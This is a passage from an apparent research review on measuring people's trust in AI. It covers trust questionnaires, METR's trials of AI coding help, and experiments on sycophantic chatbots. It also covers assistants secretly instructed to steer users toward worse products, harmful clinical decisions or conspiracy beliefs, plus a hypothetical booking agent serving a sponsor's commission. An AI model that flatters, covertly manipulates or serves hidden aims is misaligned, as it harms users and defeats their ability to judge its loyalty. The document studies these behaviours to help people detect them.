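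Newer questionnaires cover alignment more directly. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes the statement that the system is "designed to help users, not out of selfish interest". *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) follows Lee and See in dividing trust into performance, process and purpose. Before people had used a product, their answers about performance and process formed one group, and their answers about purpose formed another. After use, all three were separate. Researchers can therefore use this scale to see whether users doubt a system's purpose or its skill, though Agent B's user doubts neither.

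### Trust and distrust as separate attitudes

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so one score can measure both. Their evidence was that words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at about −.95. "Sneaky", for example, counts strongly against trust and towards distrust.

Like the newspaper experiment with TAM, this finding shows how people associate words when they have no particular system in mind. A person judging a real system could be both impressed by it and suspicious of it.

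Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 Americans. Each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. After each video, participants filled in the 12 statements with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers then compared two models, one with a single attitude and one with separate attitudes of trust and distrust, by how well they reproduced the pattern of answers.

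| | One attitude | Two attitudes | Conventional standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (1 is perfect) | .887 | .952 | At least .95 |
| Approximation error (0 is perfect) | .157 | .103 | Below .06 |

The model with two attitudes clearly fits better, though it still fails to meet one of the standards. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, much weaker than the −.95 for words. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. Another team had already found two factors in 2008. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) objects to adding reversed distrust answers to trust answers because this mixes two things that are separate in people's answers.

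Users with very different attitudes can get nearly the same single score. Suppose one user is both enthusiastic about her bank's chatbot and afraid of it, and gives a 6 to all 12 statements. Her score is 4.33. Another user has hardly thought about the chatbot and gives a 3 to each trust statement and a 2 to each distrust statement. His score is 4.25. The two will probably behave very differently when the chatbot offers to move their savings.

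McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the single score, because answers to all 12 statements were highly consistent. They add that the split may come from the wording, because every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive, and people may respond differently to negative sentences. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence against this, since trust was more strongly linked to positive feelings than distrust was to their absence. But the list of feelings was also divided into positive and negative words, so wording could have affected those results too. A scale with both positive and negative statements about distrust would be a better test.

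For AI agents, separate trust and distrust scores help less than one might hope, because they don't separate competence from alignment. The trust score includes both "the system has integrity" and "the system is reliable". Expecting a harmful outcome counts towards distrust, whether the harm would come from a fault or from a bribe. In addition, the failures in the videos were failures of competence that a viewer could notice without inside knowledge. The car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

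### The three-item version

Twelve statements are too many for measuring trust after every task, so McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three. These cover whether the user feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it.

McGrath and colleagues chose the statements most closely related to the total score and to people's intention to follow the system's advice. None of these was about integrity or deception. Answers about underhanded behaviour, for instance, correlated between .31 and .73 with intention, depending on the system and the study, while answers to "I can trust" correlated between .81 and .92. They take this to suggest that performance comes first when people decide whether to trust AI. The result also reflects the selection rule, which favours statements that predict use. A statement about a rare but serious betrayal could easily fail that test even if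 it is the one a user most needs to consider.

Scores on the short version still changed in response to betrayal. McGrath and colleagues gave the phone-plan stories to two new groups of about 180 people, half of whom answered the full scale and half the short one.

| Average trust | Full scale | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gave poor advice | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Assistant gave good advice | 5.05 | 5.22 |
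| Assistant favoured sponsors | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Assistant ignored sponsorship | 4.79 | 5.30 |

People who know that an assistant favours sponsors will say they can't trust it, so the score will drop even without a separate statement about integrity, but that statement is needed to explain the drop. On the short version, an incompetent assistant scored 2.66 and a disloyal one 2.92, so a company that saw its score fall to 2.8 would not know whether to improve its software or end its sponsorship deals. With the full scale, it could at least look at the separate answers about reliability and underhandedness.

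### A scale for generative AI

Some researchers think that scales designed for machines miss part of the trust people place in AI systems they can talk with. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 72 statements from scales for trust in technology, scales for trust in people, and their own interviews. They gave the statements to 1,546 people in China and the United States, kept the 22 that formed the clearest groups, and confirmed the grouping with another 1,426 people.

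| Group | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | AI is my close friend |
| Competence trust | 6 | The AI is reliable |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | I could talk freely to AI and know that it would want to listen |
| Perceived risk | 5 | The AI is deceptive |

Competence has its own score here, an improvement on the 1998 scale. But four of the five original distrust statements, including those about deception and underhandedness, ended up under perceived risk, along with the statement that it is risky to interact with AI. Respondents apparently treat dishonesty in a system as another kind of danger.

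The benevolence and integrity group also covers less than its name suggests. Several of its statements come from research on close relationships and concern whether the AI would keep a secret, criticise the user in front of others or find her worries silly. The statement closest to addressing a conflict of interest is that AI would not knowingly hurt the user's organisation. An agent could score well on all these statements and still choose flights for the commission, and its tact might even help it do so.

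Sun and colleagues checked the scale against other answers from the same people. Higher trust correlated with more frequent use of generative AI (r = .44) and with feeling addicted to it (r = .38). They count both as evidence that the scale predicts how much people engage with AI. That is fair, but the results also show that a high score has little to do with whether the engagement is good for the user.

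### From scores to reliance

In McGrath and colleagues' studies, trust scores and the other variables together explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use each system. The figure is high, but everyone answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a system they knew only from a paragraph. One of the intention statements was "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is hard for someone to reject after agreeing that they can trust the system. McGrath and colleagues call for tests with actual behaviour. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that designers routinely treat trust as a goal, although it may not perfectly predict reliance.

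Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured behaviour in *Adjust for Trust*. Participants solved 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI adviser. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty lay people answered science questions, half of them with an overconfident adviser, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms.

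The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Trust ratings after one problem predicted switching on the next, with correlations from .80 to .95 across the three groups.

These correlations are so high partly because the researchers grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated each rating with the share of decisions in which people switched. Suppose people switch 20 per cent of the time at a trust of 3, 40 per cent at 6 and 60 per cent at 9. The correlation is then a perfect 1, even though people with a trust of 9 don't switch 40 per cent of the time. The researchers also pooled everyone's decisions, so they can't tell how much of the correlation comes from people switching more when their own trust rises and how much comes from trusting people being more compliant in general.

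Even so, doctors were more likely to take the AI's advice when they rated their trust in it highly, whether or not the advice was right. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The conditions also made sensible trust unusually easy, because participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a traveller is never told which flight she should have taken.

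A second experiment separated two kinds of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants decided once after reading a recommendation from experts, and again after talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 per cent then rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant.

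Trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether participants sided with it (a standardised coefficient of .209, p = .040). Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt about relying on it, did not. This is weak evidence that only perceived competence matters for reliance. The result for competence only just passes the usual threshold of .05. The two kinds of trust also shared about 60 per cent of their variation, which makes their separate effects difficult to estimate. And participants rated their trust after they had decided, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it.

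People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to side with it, which goes against the idea that reliance simply follows trust. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments. Since the task had no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether following the assistant was a mistake.

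Trust and reliance can also diverge when the less trusted source is easier to use. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, which they knew made things up, but said they turned to AI more often because it was available at two in the morning and did not make them feel stupid. One student admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

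Eight students from one field are not enough to show how common this is, and the study relied on the students' own accounts of what they did. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits Lee and See's view that other pressures affect whether trust leads to reliance. It also means a company could increase reliance on a poor system without improving anyone's opinion of it, just by making the alternative slower or more embarrassing.

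### The booking agents' scores

Suppose the user of the two booking agents rates each one on the 12 statements. She gives both a 2 on every distrust statement and a 6 on every trust statement, so both score 6 out of 7. Her firm can reasonably conclude that she thinks well of both and will probably keep using them. It can also expect her to accept their suggestions more readily than a colleague whose score is 3, unless something other than trust, such as a deadline, decides the matter.

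The score does not show that either agent is loyal or even competent, or that she would be good at supervising them. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure skill with AI, Verí (2026) points out that trust scales record beliefs, which are not direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly. Verí found no validated test that covers the full range of skills needed to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions and checking its claim to have finished.

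A questionnaire could still help establish whether trust is warranted if the researcher controlled the facts. McGrath and colleagues told people about the sponsorship, and Scharowski and colleagues showed them obvious failures. A harder test would be to randomly assign people to book trips with A or B, without mentioning commissions, and then give them the full scale. If the average scores were the same, people's trust in the agents to choose the best flight would fail Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. If B scored lower, some users must have noticed a difference, and their responses to the individual statements would help show whether they thought B was underhanded or just bad at finding flights.

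## Programmers who misjudged how much AI helped them

To find out whether people who call a system useful are right, a researcher has to measure how well they work with and without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2025 with programmers who used AI to write code. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

### The 2025 trial

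Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developer could use AI on. For those tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

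The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The table's last column applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
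| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developers knew how long their tasks took. Their own time reports gave almost the same slowdown as the screen recordings, and their forecasts correlated about .6 with the actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Judging a tool's usefulness means comparing work with it to work without it, and daily experience provides only one side of that comparison. This may be why months of work barely changed their opinion.

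The recordings show some of the lost time. On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and those using Cursor accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI gave them little new information, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Several developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is not evidence that AI slowed most programmers, and they estimate that AI sped up some of the 16. The developers' misjudgement is better established than the slowdown itself, because even if the true slowdown was only 2 per cent, their final estimate was 22 percentage points too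 favourable.

### What an acceptance survey would have found

If a researcher had given these developers the TAM questionnaire on their last day, they would mostly have agreed with its usefulness statement about finishing tasks more quickly, because they thought AI had cut their time by a fifth. The researcher would probably have reported high perceived usefulness and predicted that the developers would keep using the tools. That prediction would have been right, because 69 per cent of them kept using Cursor after the trial. But a manager who took the scores as evidence of faster work would have been wrong, because AI had slowed the developers down.

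High scores would also have looked normal, since about 95 per cent of the practitioners surveyed in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reported that AI made them more productive, and about 1 per cent reported the opposite. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that the evidence of gains is strongest where researchers measured perceptions, while objective measures produced more neutral and negative results.

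The review also points to a problem with positively worded statements. A developer who disagrees that AI lets her finish tasks more quickly may think it makes no difference or that it slows her down, and her answer does not show which.

### Better tools, harder trials

Coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is a historical result. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

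Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to record.

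Developers' acceptance of AI had begun to make its usefulness harder to measure. A trial needs people willing to work without the tool, and the tool's keenest users are the least willing. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps them, but it doesn't show how much, since the developers in the first trial were also confident and misjudged how much it helped.

Surveys become more tempting as trials get harder to run. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher may spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive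 dashboard that the project hardly needs.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 result and corrected for it, though they may also do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, learning how wrong others have been can make people more cautious about their own impressions.

### From code to finished software

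Programmers who correctly judge how much AI speeds them up may still misjudge what the speed achieves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's code).

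Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The developers do not seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, but reversals are a coarse measure of quality, since a fault can stay in the code for months before anyone notices it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about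 39 to 21 per cent. He and colleagues say their checks do not show the value of the added code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but produced only 30 per cent more releases (versions ready for users).

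Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. Suppose a developer spends half her week writing code and the other half reviewing and releasing it. A tool that wrote all her code instantly could at most double the software she released, however much code it produced.

Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study is observational and leaves out most software companies build for themselves.

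The two studies show why a single usefulness score is hard to interpret. A developer who says AI has doubled her output could be right about her pull requests even if the amount of software reaching users has not doubled. Neither study compared developers' beliefs with its measurements, so neither shows that anyone was mistaken.

### Estimates of one's own score

Researchers have found similar gaps outside programming. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as in their right ones (82).

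In a second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people overestimated their scores by nearly four points with or without AI, so AI may not be the cause of this overconfidence. People with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6, even though the researchers had offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

Overrating one's score is also different from overrating the tool. In the first study, participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, so they credited it with a gain of 4.9. An earlier sample of 3,543 people solved 9.5 of the same problems without AI, which puts the actual gain at about 3.5. By this comparison, participants overrated AI's help by 1.4 problems, much less than they overrated their scores. AI did help them, so a measure of perceived usefulness would have been correct about the direction of the effect.

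People seem to judge AI's help less accurately on very small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group to predict how long tasks such as adding numbers or summarising a short text would take, and timed another group doing them.

| Average time | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
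| Saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long tasks would take them without AI, but they expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they actually did. On the easiest tasks, AI made them about ten seconds slower, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. Using AI also made them less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on these tasks it was. The tasks took less than five minutes and the model was GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for an agent that works on its own for hours.

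Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which developers completed a standard exercise 56 per cent faster with it but estimated a gain of only about 35 per cent. A manager who surveys programmers about their gains therefore can't correct the answers by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

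### Speed and ease

A slower tool may still be useful if it makes work less tiring or more pleasant. One developer in METR's first trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain why so many developers kept using Cursor. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers and found that 86 per cent were satisfied with Copilot, although around 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour.

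This is a good explanation of why people keep using a slow tool, but the METR developers were still wrong to say that AI had made them faster. People can also misjudge how much easier AI makes their work. Yu and colleagues' participants expected AI to reduce their mental effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but the measured reduction was 0.62.

TAM's usefulness scale makes speed and ease hard to separate because it averages answers about both into one score. The person who finds the work easier also may not be the one who pays for the extra time. METR paid its first group of programmers by the hour, so an extra 23 minutes on a two-hour task cost METR about $57.

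### Mistakes about competence

The developers in the METR trial misjudged how well AI could do their work and how much it helped them. Nothing in the trial suggests that the tools served anyone else's interests. A developer can correct such a mistake by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then comparing how long the tasks took with and without it.

The mistaken belief can also become true as tools improve. A programmer who wrongly thought in early 2025 that AI saved her a fifth of her time may have been right a year later without learning anything. Her trust in the tool's speed would still be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test if she would have believed the same of a slower tool.

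Neither remedy works for a mistake about an agent's aims. A user could not tell the two booking agents apart by timing them, and a more capable B might only get better at finding flights that pay a commission and still look reasonable to the user.

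## Assistants whose aims differ from their users'

The programmers in METR's trial misjudged how much their tools helped them, but nobody had designed those tools to work against them. Researchers have also tested whether users notice when an assistant serves something other than their interests, by building such assistants and comparing them with ordinary ones. In some experiments the assistant had a secret instruction, while in others it was merely too agreeable, which can happen without anyone intending it.

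### Flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 models available by mid-2025. On average, the models approved of what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

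Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

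| Change when the AI took the user's side | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that she was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The trust questionnaire had separate scores for skill and character, which the most popular trust scale lacks. The character score covered truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. Even so, both scores rose when the AI flattered people. Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

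The live chat is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have been in the right, and they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. There was also no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The imagined quarrels are a fairer test because the critical reply matched the human consensus, and people still trusted the flattering reply more.

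Distrust of AI did not protect people from flattery either. In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same kinds of reply, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattery changed their view of the quarrel about as much as it changed the other group's.

### How training on approval produces flattery

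Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A rater might compare two replies to a woman who asks whether she was right to skip her brother's wedding. One reply takes her side and the other asks how her brother felt. If raters choose the supportive reply even slightly more often, training on many such choices will make the model more likely to take the user's side. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training uses raters' approval as a proxy for the user's interests, and the two sometimes differ.

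Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, and that developers have little commercial reason to stop it because flattery encourages people to come back. Under acceptance models, flattery's effects on trust and the intention to return would count as a success.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), however, reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Most experts surveyed had expected AI advice to push people further towards their initial leanings. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

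Both findings can be true. An assistant that flatters its user may still give her enough new information to improve her decision, even if a less flattering one would improve it more. Cheng and colleagues also studied quarrels, where people may want vindication more than they do when choosing between investments.

People can notice flattery and still trust the adviser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisers. Donations were the same in all three groups, so the chatbots did not influence donations more, even though participants trusted them more.

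### Advisers with a secret instruction

An assistant with a hidden aim may have to change what the user wants, whereas a flattering one tells her what she wants to hear. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Each considered three imaginary decisions, which were either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend.

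Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. The worse products included one that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant that tried to help them. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and a third group's version also used established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

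| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Participants who mentioned ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
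| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Participants who mentioned ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

In the paper's abstract, the share of people who switched to a worse financial option with the neutral assistant is 35.8 per cent, not 28.3, which would make the effect somewhat smaller. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in the published version, the steering moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

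Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This fits the emotional decisions, where a hidden aim without tactics left the helpfulness rating almost unchanged. In financial decisions some people did notice, especially when the assistant used tactics. The tactics did not make more people switch to a worse option, but they seem to have made people more suspicious of the assistant and less fond of it. A developer who wanted to steer customers would therefore have little reason to use them. However, each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2 per cent is about five people.

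The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more participants may have had doubts than mentioned them. Nobody spent real money, and people might compare products more carefully if they were paying.

A much larger effect appeared among doctors, despite their expertise. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field in which they all worked. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer them towards treatments and diagnoses that experts considered correct in one condition, and towards harmful ones in the other.

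The harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2 to 49 per cent and cut the share of correct ones from 83 to 25 per cent. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians in the whole study reported suspecting that the model was steering them. Most of those who noticed a problem may have taken it for ordinary error and so misjudged the model's alignment.

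An AI can even increase people's trust by misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and it could substantially move belief in both directions. People whose AI had promoted the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose AI had debunked it. A later correction reversed the change in belief.

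### Sponsored and one-sided advice

The secret instructions in these experiments were harsher than most commercial ones would be. A company that sells recommendations wants customers to buy from its sponsors and usually has no wish to harm them. Most of the e-book shoppers studied by Salvi and colleagues did not notice this kind of steering. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that chatbots can also use what they learn about a person to personalise undisclosed advertising. Many of their participants said the AI had influenced their decisions, but someone can recognise that influence and still think the advice was impartial.

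An assistant can steer people without saying anything false. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference, the study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The experts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

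The experts followed the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's randomly assigned preferences on method were enough to predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. More than half of the experts felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When the experts explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

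None of these choices was a mistake, so the experiment does not show that the experts relied on the agent too much. It does show that a person's own account may reveal little about who influenced her. Similarly, if a traveler were choosing between two reasonable flights and booking agent B gave her three true reasons to prefer the airline that pays the agent's developer, she might later give those reasons as her own.

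### A game about motives

In most of these experiments, a user who trusted the assistant could have been trusting its knowledge, its motives or both. Economists use a game that requires little skill. One player, the investor, receives some money and can send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back.

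Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, used a version in which the trustee was a chatbot. Each participant started with 100 points, which were worth real money. If she sent x points, the AI received 3x and chose an amount y to return. She ended with

(100 − x) + y

points. The researchers told her that nobody knew how the AI made its decision and that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

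| Points she sends | Points the AI receives | She ends with, if it returns nothing | She ends with, if it returns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 125 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The participant and the AI played only once, so an AI that cared only about its own points would return nothing, and a participant who was sure of this should keep all 100 points. Returning points takes no expertise, so the amount she sends depends mainly on whether she expects the AI to treat her fairly even when it could gain by being unfair. A question such as "How much do you trust the AI system?" cannot isolate that expectation.

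The amount sent still measures more than trust in motives. A participant may send 50 points because she enjoys gambling or likes being generous. Researchers could estimate how much of the amount came from her willingness to gamble by adding a round in which a random draw decides the return.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the game to test whether a more humanlike chatbot gains more trust. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Before the game, participants spent a few minutes talking with a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. The chatbot had a human name and a warm, informal style for some participants, and was plain and factual for others.

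People found the warmer chatbot more humanlike and sent it more messages, but they did not trust it with more points. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out anything but a small effect. Reported trust did not rise overall either. In exploratory results by country, the humanlike designs seemed to increase reported trust in Brazil and reduce it in Japan, but each comparison involved only about 100 people per version.

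This is reassuring evidence that friendliness alone does not persuade people to hand over money to an AI they know is self-interested. The finding may not hold for an assistant that people have confided in for months. The researchers also disclosed the AI's motive, which a developer with a hidden motive would not do, so the game shows only how people respond to a conflict of interest they know about.

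Unlike a questionnaire, the game also records the AI's own behaviour, because the researchers did not fix in advance how much it would return. A researcher can therefore compare how much people trusted an AI with how fairly it treated them. But the comparison covers only the game, and an AI that shared its points generously could still take commissions on flights.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

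The strongest contrary evidence comes from politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the largest field test described here of a chatbot with a hidden aim. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

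| | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. They conclude that experiments that assign people to such arguments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is a good reason to doubt that an assistant with a hidden political aim could easily change its users' political views in passing.

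The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so the result does not mean that people resist persuasion better when its purpose is hidden. That difference could matter a great deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuades better than skilled people largely because it supplies more information quickly, and a few remarks in passing leave little room for that.

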